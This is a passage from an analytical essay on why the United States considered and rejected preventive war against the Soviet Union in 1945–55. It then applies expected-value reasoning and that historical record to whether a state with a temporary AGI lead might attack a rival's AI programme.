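While the council was discussing Korea, Eisenhower ordered a wider review of policy toward the Soviet Union, called Project Solarium after the White House sunroom where he and his advisers had planned it. Three teams each had to make the best case for a different strategy. They disagreed mainly about whether time favored the United States.

Kennan led Task Force A, which defended a version of containment. It was instructed to assume that "time can be used to the advantage of the free world," according to the official summary in *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)* (1953). On this view, if the United States and its allies stayed strong long enough, Soviet power would decline until it no longer threatened them. Task Force B proposed to draw a line around the Soviet bloc and threaten general war if Moscow crossed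 it. Task Force C thought that time was working against the United States and wanted to start breaking up the Soviet bloc, at a substantial risk of war.

A fourth strategy came closer to the proposals of the monopoly years. The panel that drafted the teams' instructions, led by the retired Air Force general James Doolittle, also suggested studying a plan to give Moscow about two years to agree to American terms or face general war. Russell had wanted the same kind of ultimatum before the Soviet Union had the bomb, but this one would have expired in 1955, after the danger year of NSC-68. It would also have given the Soviet Union two years to prepare or strike first. Eisenhower's officials did not assign the plan to a team.

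Kennan's group had to show that the country could sustain a policy of waiting. They judged the risk of general war "not high" but accepted that, if nothing changed, Soviet leaders would soon be able to do massive damage to American cities. They estimated that their policy would cost about $40 billion a year or more in the long run and that the economy could bear this for at least ten years, and they recommended keeping taxes at their current level or raising them. They thought the greater danger was political, because voters and Congress might tire of paying.

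Lay's summary also shows that containment in 1953 was less passive than the word suggests. Task Force A wanted to reunify Germany and so begin rolling back Soviet control of Eastern Europe, and it suggested considering a public announcement that the United States would feel free to use atomic weapons against local aggression. But it wanted to do both without increasing the risk of general war. On 29 October the National Security Council (1953) adopted a new basic policy, which kept containment and relied more heavily on the threat of atomic retaliation.

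### Eisenhower's memorandum to Dulles

Eisenhower was less sure than Kennan's group that the country could keep paying. On 8 September 1953, four weeks after the Soviet thermonuclear test, he replied to a memorandum from Dulles on overseas bases and ways to reduce tension with Moscow. The State Department's *United States National Security Policy* includes his reply.

He reasoned that the United States would always have to be ready to do more damage to the Soviet Union than the Soviets could expect to do in return. That would deter an attack, but if the contest went on indefinitely, its cost would drive the country into either war or some form of dictatorship. Americans would then have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate."

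Eisenhower's argument differs from the one that Nixon and Smith made. They feared a stronger Soviet Union, while he feared what decades of preparation would do to the United States even if no war came. The earlier calculation left this cost out. Call it K, and suppose that the country has to go on paying it if a strike fails. Waiting then costs K + p × C2, and striking costs C1 + (1 − s) × (K + p × C2). A strike does less expected harm when:

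p > C1 / (s × C2) − K / C2

In the first example, war now did 10 units of harm, a later war did 100, and a strike had an even chance of working, so the threshold was 0.2. If permanent readiness does 5 units of harm, the threshold falls to 0.15. If it does 20, which is perhaps how Eisenhower would have rated the loss of free government, the threshold falls to zero, and a strike would do no more expected harm than waiting even if a later war were impossible.

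The passage is startling from a president, but it is conditional. Eisenhower wrote that Americans would have to consider the question if the burden became unbearable, and he did not say how they should answer it. In the same memorandum he emphatically agreed with Dulles that the United States should make new efforts to relax tensions, and he raised the idea of both sides withdrawing troops from Europe. In that context, he seems to have been describing where an endless arms race could lead as a reason to look for a way out of it. Still, he treated preventive war as something a responsible government might one day have to consider, which Truman had refused to do in public.

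### Project Control and the rejection of preventive war

The Air War College remained interested in the subject after Anderson left. In 1953 and 1954 Colonel Raymond Sleeper directed a study there called Project Control, on how the United States might use its air superiority to change Soviet policy. One of its models was Britain's use of aircraft to police Iraq between the world wars. In the first phase, persuasion, American planes would fly over Soviet territory to back up political demands. If Moscow resisted, the United States would apply increasing force, and in the last phase it would supervise the defeated country.

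Sleeper's group could argue that they were not proposing preventive war, because Moscow could give in at any stage, as it could have under Russell's ultimatum. But a government is unlikely to let a rival's bombers take control of its airspace, especially when it has atomic bombs of its own, so the persuasion phase would probably have led to fighting.

In the spring of 1954 an advance study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested in a briefing that the United States consider "deliberately precipitating war" with the Soviet Union in the near future, before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a real menace to American territory. Ridgway, by then the Army's chief of staff, objected that the proposal was contrary to every principle on which the nation had been founded. The Chiefs did not adopt it, though some of them kept pressing for a tougher policy while the United States was still ahead.

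Eisenhower's government settled the matter in its annual review of security policy. A draft of December 1954, which he approved with changes the following January, ruled out both preventive war and "acts intended to provoke war" for the United States and its allies. The ban on provocation was as important as the ban on preventive war, because without it an official could have opposed preventive war while favoring a demand, or a campaign of flights over Soviet cities, that was likely to provoke the Soviet Union into attacking first.

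### Trachtenberg's "wasting asset"

The historian Marc Trachtenberg used a phrase like Smith's in the title of *A "Wasting Asset"*, an article published alongside Dingman's in 1988. He argued that preventive war thinking was far more common in the government than historians had realized, and that the changing atomic balance shaped American policy as a whole. In his account, American leaders were cautious in the first year of the Korean War because they felt weak. They became more willing to escalate in 1952 and 1953, after the buildup took effect, and drew back again as Soviet forces caught up. He reads NSC-68 as a plan to become strong enough to push the Soviet Union back, not just contain it.

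Much of this section's evidence supports the first part of Trachtenberg's argument. Smith and Nixon argued in the National Security Council for acting before the United States lost its advantage, and Eisenhower himself raised the possibility of starting a war. Trachtenberg had not expected to reach this view. In a discussion of his later essays by Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, the political scientist Richard Betts credits him with admitting that research had shown him to be wrong about how common preventive motives were.

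In the roundtable, Betts thought that Trachtenberg made too little of the difference between preemptive and preventive war. The difference matters for the early 1950s because much of the planning that looks aggressive, including the exception in NSC-68 for an attack about to land, was preemptive. Betts also found Trachtenberg a little too sympathetic to preventive war, since he explained its attractions without stressing its drawbacks as strongly. Another reviewer, the German historian Jost Dülffer, replied that preemption had only ever been a secondary option against the Soviet Union and that no president took it up.

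Robert Jervis, who introduced the discussion, doubted Trachtenberg's method. Trachtenberg tends to assemble scattered actions into a consistent policy, whereas leaders often improvise under pressure and pursue contradictory aims. Eisenhower, for example, wrote about starting a war and withdrawing troops from Europe in the same few pages of his memorandum.

Korea also fits poorly with the claim that policy followed the military balance. Dingman finds that the United States made its most serious atomic deployment in April 1951, when by Trachtenberg's account American leaders still felt weak. They acted most mildly in the spring of 1953, when the United States was much stronger. Trachtenberg could answer that Truman faced a worse crisis in 1951 than Eisenhower did in 1953, and that Eisenhower's National Security Council did approve a plan for atomic strikes on China if the war expanded. But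 in that case, the crisis and Truman's need to dismiss MacArthur explain more of what happened than the military balance does.

Believing that the American lead would shrink over time did not commit anyone to supporting preventive war. Nitze believed this as fully as Anderson did, but he used it to argue for a larger defense budget.

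## Why preventive war was rejected

The United States never attacked the Soviet Union for several reasons. During the monopoly it had too few bombs to win, and its officials thought they had years in which to build more. By 1952 it had far more bombs, but the Soviet Union could hit back and could still overrun Western Europe. Many officials also believed that starting a war was wrong, and they said so in secret papers as well as in speeches. Historians disagree about whether that belief would have stopped a president who thought a strike would be quick and bring few losses, an option neither Truman nor Eisenhower had.

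### How seriously officials took the idea

*War for Peace*, a 1990 article by the historians Russell Buhite and Christopher Hamel, traces the idea of preventive war through the U.S. government from 1945 to 1955. Silverstone (2003), in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?*, reports that they attributed its rejection to both practical and moral objections. He also repeats their claim that Forrestal and Vandenberg urged Truman during the Berlin blockade to consider carrying out the Broiler war plan. RAND found no evidence that either man urged a preventive war. According to Forrestal's diary, Truman did assure him in September 1948 that he would use atomic weapons if necessary, but Truman was describing how he would fight a war rather than deciding to start one.

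The evidence is better from 1950 on. That July, American officials asked their British counterparts whether the two countries should attack the Soviet Union if China entered the Korean War. The British did not support the idea, and the Americans dropped it. In January 1951, Stuart Symington sent Truman a plan to leave Korea, fight China by air and sea, and bomb the Soviet Union with atomic weapons if it joined the fighting. Truman dismissed the plan as "Top Secret malarky." Yet RAND also cites diary entries in which Truman himself considered ending the Korean War with an atomic ultimatum to Stalin.

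Eisenhower returned to the question of preventive war several times after his 1953 memorandum to Dulles. At a conference in Bermuda that December, Churchill suggested that if the Russians meant to destroy the free countries, perhaps the allies should act before Moscow had as many bombs as America. Eisenhower answered that the idea ought to be considered. In June 1954 he asked the National Security Council whether the United States should "now get ready to fight the Soviet Union," and added that he had never raised the question facetiously.

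RAND thinks it almost certain that Eisenhower never came close to choosing preventive war. That is probably right, since neither he nor Truman is known to have ordered preparations for one. Buhite and Hamel are also right that the idea reached the top of the government. Both presidents considered that they might one day have to launch a first strike, but they pursued other policies.

### Military weakness

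RAND puts military weakness first among its explanations, and that explanation is strong for 1946 to 1948. A president who wanted a preventive war in those years would have had good reason to wait until he had more bombs.

Most opponents of preventive war did not know how weak the United States was, because the size of its atomic stockpile was secret. Joseph Davies, a former ambassador to Moscow, called talk of war with Russia "insanity" in November 1945. Henry Wallace called it "not only immoral, but stupid." Neither based his objection on the number of bombs. Several of the generals who favored striking were among the few who knew that number. Weakness therefore does little to explain who took which side. It could still explain the decision, because Truman, who made it, learned the size of the stockpile in April 1947.

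The Office of Net Assessment study raises a different objection. If Truman had wanted to use the monopoly, he could have spent much more on bombs and bombers, so the shortage itself needs explaining. Silverstone also notes that Truman never ordered a crash program to make a preventive war possible. This objection is only partly fair for the period before April 1947, when Truman did not know how small the stockpile was, but it is stronger for the period after. The United States was short of bombs and bombers partly because its government was not planning to attack anyone.

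American military weakness also becomes a less convincing explanation with each year after 1949. RAND cites an estimate that the Soviet Union had about 50 bombs in 1952, a small fraction of the American total. By March 1954, Strategic Air Command had 150 long-range B-36s and 685 medium bombers, but the government still refused to strike.

### Western Europe as a hostage

American planners expected the Soviet army to answer an attack by occupying Western Europe. Western Europe was in effect a hostage, and it remained one after the shortage of bombs ended. In July 1954 the Joint Chiefs asked the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group what a full atomic offensive would achieve. The group reported in February 1955 that it would kill 60 million people and virtually wipe out the Soviet bloc's industry. Soviet forces might still have supplies for four to seven months of fighting, and the allies could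 probably hold them in Central Europe for no more than one or two months. With another 100 weapons to use against troops, the allies would have a fair chance of holding out for five or six months.

Eisenhower had approved the policy rejecting preventive war a month earlier, so he cannot have relied on these figures. But they show that a large stockpile had not solved the problem the Harmon committee described in 1949.

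The size of the Soviet Union's lead on the ground is disputed. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter of Avey's book *Tempting Fate*, calls the conventional balance in the monopoly years roughly even. But the largest US advantage it identifies is economic strength, which would have counted in the third year of a war and not in the first two months, the period that mattered for Paris and Brussels.

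The bomb protected Western Europe because the United States could threaten to use it if the Soviet army attacked. A preventive war would have carried out that threat before any attack, giving the Soviet army a strong reason to invade. The Office of Net Assessment study overlooks this when it argues that the Soviet army's strength should have made Washington more eager to keep its atomic monopoly, on the grounds that only the bomb balanced that army and losing the monopoly was a disaster worth fighting to prevent.

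Officials also did not know what to do after a victory. Forrestal said that deciding what to do with the Russians after conquering them was a separate problem from conquering them. Eisenhower thought that occupying the defeated countries would be far beyond American resources, and once remarked that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one. A larger arsenal eased the shortage of bombs but made this problem worse, because a more destructive war would leave more devastated territory to govern.

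### Moral aversion to striking first

George Quester, a political scientist, is the main author to treat morality as the chief reason. Silverstone describes Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) as firmly concluding that democratic norms explain the American decision. The Office of Net Assessment study, which also appears to be Quester's work, argues that Americans did not see themselves as people who could start a war. They remembered Pearl Harbor as proof that other countries started wars. A president who wanted to attack would therefore have had to make Moscow seem to fire first. The first violent Communist assault across a recognized line came in Korea, ten months after the first Soviet atomic test.

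Stimson, by then retired, called preventive war "worse than nonsense" and thought Americans would be tragically miscast as conquerors. Dean Acheson said in June 1950, before the Korean War began, that a preventive war would violate every moral principle of the American people.

Silverstone finds moral objections to preventive war at every stage of the debate, but also moral arguments for it. James Burnham wrote that if a sudden blow would save lives overall, striking it was "morally obligatory." Eisenhower, in a memorandum to Dulles, wrote of a duty to future generations. So moral concern alone did not determine which policy a person favored. Silverstone concludes that the monopoly years never truly tested America's moral limits, because the country could not have carried out a successful attack. This cautious conclusion fits the monopoly years better than the stronger claim in the publisher's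 description of his 2007 book, *Preventive War and American Democracy*, which credits the norm against preventive war with "a decisive restraining effect."

Silverstone lists three reasons why Eisenhower rejected preventive war and calls none of them moral. By 1954 a Soviet counterattack would have killed millions of Americans, nobody knew what to do with the world after such a war, and Congress could not have debated and declared one in secret. The third reason is doubtful as an explanation. RAND quotes a diary entry in which Eisenhower made this point about Congress, but he wrote it in January 1956, a year after he had rejected preventive war. He was considering preemption, a surprise attack during a month's warning of a Soviet one. In the same sentence he wrote that such an attack would be "against our traditions," so he evidently had some moral or historical objection too, even if he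 did not base his argument on it.

### Whether the moral reasons were a cover

Officials had good reasons to sound more principled in public than they were. A president who said he would not attack because he had too few bombs would have weakened deterrence. Refusing on principle did not reveal the shortage, and it reassured the allies. George Marshall, as secretary of defense in 1950, argued that the moral advantage of not starting a war outweighed any military advantage of starting one. He was treating a good reputation as useful in the Cold War.

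Eisenhower's public and private remarks differ the most. In June 1954, he told the National Security Council that his question about fighting the Soviet Union was serious. In August, he told reporters that he "wouldn't listen to anyone seriously" who proposed a preventive war.

The moral objections were, however, at least partly sincere. NSC-68 raised them in secret, for Truman and a few senior officials, and Ridgway recorded his in a private memorandum. Opponents who knew nothing about the stockpile could not have been using moral arguments to hide its size.

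The role of morality in the presidents' decisions is harder to determine. Truman and Eisenhower each had both moral and practical reasons to reject preventive war, so their refusals do not show which reasons were necessary. Truman's diary suggests that his scruples had limits, at least when he wrote privately about a war he wanted to end.

### Voters and allies

The political scientist Randall Schweller argues that democracies do not start preventive wars against rising powers, because voters dislike bearing the burdens of wars that nobody has forced on them and because such wars offend their values. The polls that Silverstone collects fit his argument well. In July 1950, weeks into the Korean War, 15 percent of Americans wanted to declare war on the Soviet Union and 79 percent did not. In August 1954 Gallup asked about going to war while the United States still had the advantage in atomic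 and hydrogen bombs, and 13 percent agreed while 76 percent disagreed. Yet that October 64 percent thought a major war with the Soviet Union was bound to come sooner or later. Many Americans expected a war but opposed starting one. Pollsters did not ask them why, so the answers could reflect conscience, fear or a hope that diplomacy would work.

Public opinion probably limited what politicians could propose more than what a president could do. NSC-68 predicted that Americans would rally to a war once it began, even though the responsibility for starting it would trouble them. Democracies can also start preventive wars. In 2002, 77 percent of the Senate and 69 percent of the House voted to authorize a war against Iraq that Silverstone classes as preventive. But that war did not involve dropping hundreds of atomic bombs on cities, so it is weak evidence of whether Americans would have supported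 one that did.

Allied governments had more direct power over an American attack because most American bombers needed their airfields. This power was greatest during the monopoly and declined as B-36s entered service. Britain's answer in July 1950 shows that Washington took allied opinion seriously, though the officials who asked may not have been very committed to the idea.

Worry about losing allies could also be a reason to consider war. Eisenhower asked his question in June 1954 because Dulles had warned that the alliance might fall apart if the United States kept taking a harder line against Moscow. Eisenhower reasoned that if the United States was going to lose its allies, it might have to consider fighting while it still had them.

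### Containment and the belief that there was time

Kennan's case for containment gave officials a reason to think they could wait. This best explains why they rejected preventive war from 1947 to 1949. It does not explain the first months of the debate, since officers were writing about first strikes before he sent the long telegram. It also explains less in the early 1950s, when NSC-68 and Eisenhower both doubted that time was on America's side and containment was attractive mainly because the alternatives looked worse.

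Containment could also help a government judge whether war was necessary. Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that cannot tell whether a rising rival is hostile. Limited containment short of war can help it find out, because the rival has less to gain by hiding its aims. American officials learned something similar from Berlin, where Stalin pushed hard but avoided a fight. Not all of them drew Kennan's conclusion, and some became more alarmed as Soviet power grew.

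The time available to American leaders depended on the Soviet bomb program, which they understood poorly. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) study power shifts caused by a state's investment in weapons. In their account, if a rival can see the investment perfectly, there is no war, because the threat of a preventive attack deters the state from investing. If the state can hide the investment, it may try to finish a weapon before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

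The Soviet Union did present the United States with a finished weapon, but the threat of attack had not deterred Stalin, and the United States had not attacked on suspicion. The simplest way to reconcile this with Debs and Monteiro's argument is that a threat of preventive war deters only if the attacker would be better off fighting than letting its rival arm. The United States probably would not have been better off fighting in the late 1940s, and Stalin may have realized this.

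American officials knew that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb, but not how soon it would succeed or where the plants were. Without the plants' locations, a strike was less likely to work. Because officials believed a Soviet bomb was years away, it was reasonable to put off the decision.

Even an official who thought in mid-1948 that a strike would do more good than harm could have had reason to wait. Suppose the official expected a strike's value to rise by half over the next year as the stockpile grew, but to fall to zero after a Soviet test. If the chance of a test within the year was 5 percent, waiting was worth 0.95 × 1.5, or about 1.4 times as much as striking at once. Striking immediately would have been better only if that chance exceeded one in three, and the CIA then considered a test even by mid-1950 only remotely possible. On these assumptions, an advocate who trusted the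 CIA should have waited, and the Soviet Union would have tested its bomb before the strike took place.

### Which explanations depend on one another

| Explanation | Monopoly, 1945–49 | Superiority, 1950–54 |
|---|---|---|
| Too few bombs and bombers | Strong | Weaker each year |
| Western Europe as a hostage | Strong | Still strong |
| Moral aversion | Real, but practical obstacles left it untested | Clear in Truman's public statements, less so in Eisenhower's private ones |
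| Voters | Probably a limit | A limit, with clear polling evidence |
| Allies | Strong, because bombers needed their airfields | Somewhat weaker |
| Confidence in containment | Absent at first, strong from 1947 | Under growing doubt |
| Belief that the Soviet bomb was years away | Strong | None |

Several of these explanations worked only in combination. Officials tolerated a small stockpile because they thought the Soviet bomb was years away. If the CIA had predicted a Soviet bomb by 1949, Truman might have built bombs faster, and the shortage would have explained less. Confidence in containment depended partly on the same forecast. Voters' opposition probably came partly from moral aversion, so treating the two as separate causes would count some of that aversion twice.

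The danger to Western Europe comes closest to explaining the rejection by itself. It existed throughout, did not depend on anyone's forecast, and could have stopped even a president with no moral objection. Moral aversion might also have been enough, but the monopoly years offer poor evidence for this, because Truman would have lacked the means to win in 1948 even if he had felt no scruples. Scruples probably made the most difference between 1950 and 1952, when the military case for striking was strongest and Truman rejected it most firmly. Quester's explanation is therefore more convincing for the years just after the monopoly than for the monopoly itself.

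### Whether a strike would have ended the Soviet program

A strike in 1948 would probably have delayed the Soviet bomb without preventing it. American bombers could have hit the program's main plants only by luck, and the Soviet Union would have kept many of its scientists and the design Fuchs had supplied. RAND argues that removing a state's nuclear threat for good generally requires replacing its government, which usually means invading and occupying the country. It cites Iraq, which rebuilt its nuclear program after Israel bombed the reactor at Osirak. The United States had no army that could have occupied the Soviet Union in 1948.

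According to RAND, a preventive war would probably have left Moscow in control of continental Europe. If so, a Soviet government that survived the atomic attack could have used Western Europe's factories and scientists to help it build a bomb. In the Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019), Silverstone said that most states that fight preventive wars create the danger they meant to avoid, because the victim wants revenge.

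By 1952 an American strike could have done much more damage to the industry behind the Soviet atomic program, but it would not have been certain to destroy the bombs already made. Even in 1955, when the United States had roughly twice as many weapons as in 1953, the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group could not promise that an attack would neutralize the Soviet atomic force, because intelligence was poor on the airfields where Soviet bombers might disperse. A 1952 attack might have stopped bomb production for years and still brought atomic retaliation, most likely on Britain and other countries within easy range. Nobody can say how long the program would have taken to recover, since that depends on whether the Soviet state survived.

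### What the later peace proves

The Soviet Union kept its bombs, but it never fought a nuclear war with the United States, and the Cold War ended. RAND sees this history as evidence that deterrence and containment were sound. It is some evidence, but less than it seems, because bad decisions can also turn out well.

About 42 years passed between the first Soviet nuclear test and the end of the Soviet Union. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one throughout that period would have been about 66 percent (0.99 to the power of 42). At 2 percent a year it would have been 43 percent, and at 0.1 percent, 96 percent. Because no nuclear war occurred, someone who initially considered annual risks of 2 percent and 0.1 percent equally likely should now favor the lower figure by a little more than two to one, although the world may have been lucky.

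The Office of Net Assessment study adds that the full results of refusing to strike in the 1940s are not yet known. It argues that the Soviet bomb made it easier for other countries to get their own, so a future nuclear war between any of them could make the refusal look worse. But an American attack could equally have led every government to build a bomb in secret as fast as it could.

Gray calls preventive war a gamble, but so was refusing it. The odds that mattered were those a president could have estimated at the time. Suppose a war in 1948 would have killed 20 million people and a later thermonuclear war 300 million. If the risk of the later war was 1 percent a year, its probability over 41 years was about 34 percent. A strike with an even chance of ending the danger for good would have saved lives on average if that probability was above 20 / (0.5 × 300), or 13 percent, which it was.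 If the strike had only one chance in ten, the threshold rises to 67 percent, and refusing was the better bet even though the later war was quite likely. The United States had no plan to occupy the Soviet Union and no reliable list of its atomic plants, so the strike's chance of success was closer to one in ten.

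## Whether a state with a temporary AGI lead would strike to keep it

A state that builds AGI before anyone else could face Truman's choice between using its advantage against a rival and letting the rival catch up. Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action might lead to war, and judged the probability of war to be low. But they found war more likely to be used to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. If they are right, the state that is ahead is more likely to attack than its rival, as it was in the 1940s.

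### What would tempt the leader

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version of their paper, reaches the same conclusions but compares the chances of "preventive attacks" instead of preventive war. Sabotaging a laboratory's computers or hitting one data center with a missile is a preventive attack, but it need not start a war. The new wording makes the finding easier to accept, because a leader might use limited force against a rival even if a full war remained very unlikely.

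*Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research (Clark, 2025), lists the four variables in the RAND framework: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is. Conflict here includes a stronger rival making excessive demands without fighting. In order, these variables roughly match the harm from a later war (C2), the chance that a strike ends the danger (s), the cost of striking (C1) and the probability of the later war (p) in the earlier calculation.

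According to RAND, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect these to last for whoever gets there first. But a state already in front has little reason to attack if being first gives it a lasting advantage whatever the rival does. The leader most tempted to strike would believe that AGI is decisive while only one state has it and that the rival will soon have it too. General Anderson and his allies believed roughly this about the atomic bomb.

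Uncertainty about AGI may help explain why an AGI monopoly is more dangerous once it exists. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty can strengthen the pressure for preventive action but can also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they cannot measure. A state that already has AGI knows more about what the technology can do than a state that only fears it, so doubt would hold it back less. The state with AGI might also have better means of attack.

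The atomic monopoly and a temporary AGI lead differ in most of the conditions that matter to an attacker:

| Condition | United States, 1945–49 | A state with a temporary AGI lead |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the lead | Four years | Months, if it resembles today's American lead |
| View of the rival's progress | Very poor until the first test | Good for large buildings, poor for secret research |
| Destroying the program | Planners could not locate the plants | Many targets, and models that the rival can copy |
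| Retaliation | The Soviet army could take Western Europe | The rival could destroy the leader's own cities |
| Control of the technology | The government owned it | Private companies develop it |
| Options short of force | Buying up uranium, containment, building more bombs | Chip controls, better security, stronger defenses |

### How long the lead would last

In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States led China in frontier models, the most capable AI models, by a matter of months. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, also says Chinese developers are close behind. It thinks the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act against Chinese evasion of export controls and against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic competes with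 Chinese developers and would benefit from these measures.

A lead in today's models is only a rough guide to how long an AGI monopoly would last. Espionage could shorten the monopoly, as it shortened the atomic one by a year or two. But a lead of a few months could matter more if AI speeds up AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argues that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of "mere months could be decisive." In those months the leader might go from roughly human-level systems to ones far beyond any human.

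*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade if nobody agrees to slow down. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace, a longer lead than the United States had over the Soviet Union. Sceptics cited in the paper reply that procurement and production would slow down even brilliant ideas.

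Even if research became ten times faster, government deliberation would not. Truman could reasonably put off the question of preventive war for years, but a short lead makes waiting harder to justify. Suppose the leading state sees a one-in-six chance each month that its rival will catch up, or six months on average, and that a strike becomes 10 percent more valuable each month as the state's own technology improves. Waiting a month is then worth 5/6 × 1.1, or about 0.92 times as much as striking at once. A state that already thought a strike would do more good than harm should therefore not wait, and would have almost no time to find out whether that judgment was wrong.

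### What the leader could see and destroy

The United States learned of the Soviet bomb from radioactive dust, but a rival's first AGI would leave no such trace. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, describes a phase in which either the United States or China has AGI and the other does not. He warns that this phase might blur into the ones before and after it, because AGI may not arrive at a single observable moment. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often very inaccurate.

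The leading state could therefore repeat the CIA's mistake of 1949 and think it had years left, or make the opposite mistake and attack a rival that was nowhere near AGI. It would have some advantages over the CIA, because large data centers are hard to hide and Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to download and test. The main difficulty would be secret models. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds it hard to imagine intelligence on a rival's progress that would be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

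Mazarr also doubts that either country could destroy the other's program, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hitting a few is much easier, and in March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But a national AI program also includes chip factories, power supplies, researchers and the models themselves. A trained model is a file, and a government expecting an attack could keep copies in many places. A copied model would also be hard to destroy with missiles, just as American bombers in 1948 could not have destroyed the design that Fuchs had supplied.

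Chips are harder to replace than files, so an attack on data centers could still slow a rival down. In 1948 a strike would only have postponed the problem, but if AI research were moving fast enough, another six months might let the leader make its advantage permanent. A strike that merely delayed the rival would then count as a success, which raises s in the calculation. The rival could lower s again by spreading its computing over many protected sites, as RAND advises developers to do.

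### A rival with nuclear weapons

The largest difference between the two cases is that the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1948, while China and Russia have them now. The chance to attack China before it could retaliate with nuclear weapons ended decades ago. The third premise of the argument for preventive war, that a later war would be far worse than a war now, is also much harder to defend when either war could destroy both countries' cities.

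The earlier formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that the later war the leader fears would be nuclear, and that a strike now has a probability r of starting an equally destructive nuclear war. If the strike's other costs are small by comparison, C1 is r × C2, and the condition for striking becomes:

p > r / s

The strike is justified only if it lowers the chance of a later war by more than it raises the chance of one now. If it has a 5 percent chance of causing a nuclear war and a 30 percent chance of ending the danger, a later war must be more than 17 percent likely without it. If the chance of causing a nuclear war is 20 percent, the threshold rises to 67 percent. At 30 percent or above, the strike would not be justified even if a later war were certain. A leader who also feared being dominated without a war would have to count that as a harm of waiting, which lowers the threshold.

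Karl Mueller, who led RAND's 2006 study of first strikes, thinks American and Chinese nuclear forces may do much to discourage a large attack on either country's AI infrastructure. But in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that subtler, more limited or more ambiguous attacks would have little or no potential to provoke a nuclear response. Nobody knows what kind of attack would be enough to provoke one. A leader today could corrupt a rival's software or sabotage its power supply and deny it, while Truman had no comparable way to slow the Soviet bomb. A preventive attack is therefore more likely to be sabotage than bombing, though sabotage would probably delay the rival less and could still lead to escalation if the rival traced it.

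### Who would make the decision

The American government owned its atomic bombs, the plants that made them and the bombers that carried them. By contrast, companies build the most advanced AI systems and sell access to them. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. A president who wanted to preserve an American monopoly on AGI might find that no single company held it, because several American companies were only a few months apart.

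Private control makes an attack harder in some ways. A government needs a company's cooperation to use its AGI militarily, the company's staff, customers and foreign investors may object, and the government might know less about the technology than the company does. But the government can bomb a foreign data center with missiles it already has, without using AGI. Private ownership is therefore a weaker check on a preventive attack than the Atomic Energy Commission's custody of atomic weapons was on the Air Force. Mueller notes that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use AGI developed by an American company. That doubt could make an American lead less frightening to them, but it gives Washington no reason to stop worrying about a Chinese lead.

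Some officials may soon study such an attack in detail. CNAS recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes wants the government to examine diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centers, including preventive strikes. In his scenario, China makes a surprise breakthrough and is about to get AGI first, so his case is partly about a leader that is about to lose its lead. Like the Joint Chiefs' paper of September 1945, this is contingency planning, not a recommendation to attack. The exercise could even discourage an attack by showing officials how many targets they would have to hit.

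### What the leader could do instead

The United States tried to prolong its atomic monopoly by buying up uranium, and export controls on advanced chips are the closest modern equivalent. Chips may be the better thing to control, because few companies can make the most advanced ones, while prospectors can find new uranium deposits, as Soviet ones did in Germany. Even so, Anthropic's complaint about evasion suggests that the controls don't fully work. CNAS (2026) reports continuing disagreement over whether the United States should restrict China's access to chips at all, and over how to regulate increasingly capable Chinese open-source models. Chip controls could also mislead officials about a rival's progress, as the uranium policy misled the CIA.

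A leader could also prepare for its rival to catch up. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. It does not present these measures as a way to win the race or slow anyone down. They resemble the buildup in NSC-68, which Nitze hoped would make 200 Soviet bombs less dangerous. The less harm a rival's AGI would do, the less risk it is worth taking to prevent it. As another fallback, CNAS suggests preparing to steal or reverse engineer China's AGI if China gets there first.

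These alternatives are about as good as those Truman had, and chip controls are probably better than the uranium purchases were. They would look inadequate only to a leader convinced that a rival with AGI could disarm the leader's country within months. The case for attacking therefore depends heavily on whether AGI could disarm a country with nuclear weapons that quickly.

### Whether AGI would undo nuclear deterrence

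James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a state with a temporary AGI lead probably could not strike to keep that lead. To escape nuclear retaliation, the state would need either to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or to build a nearly perfect defense against them.

A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles, and hit them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right on the first attempt, because nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions. Fearon thinks even AGI could not reliably estimate the odds of success. The rival could also add decoys and move its forces at random, which no intelligence could predict. A cyberattack on the rival's command systems might disable its weapons for a while, but the attacker would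 have to destroy them before the rival recovered. The rival could reduce this risk by cutting those systems off from outside networks.

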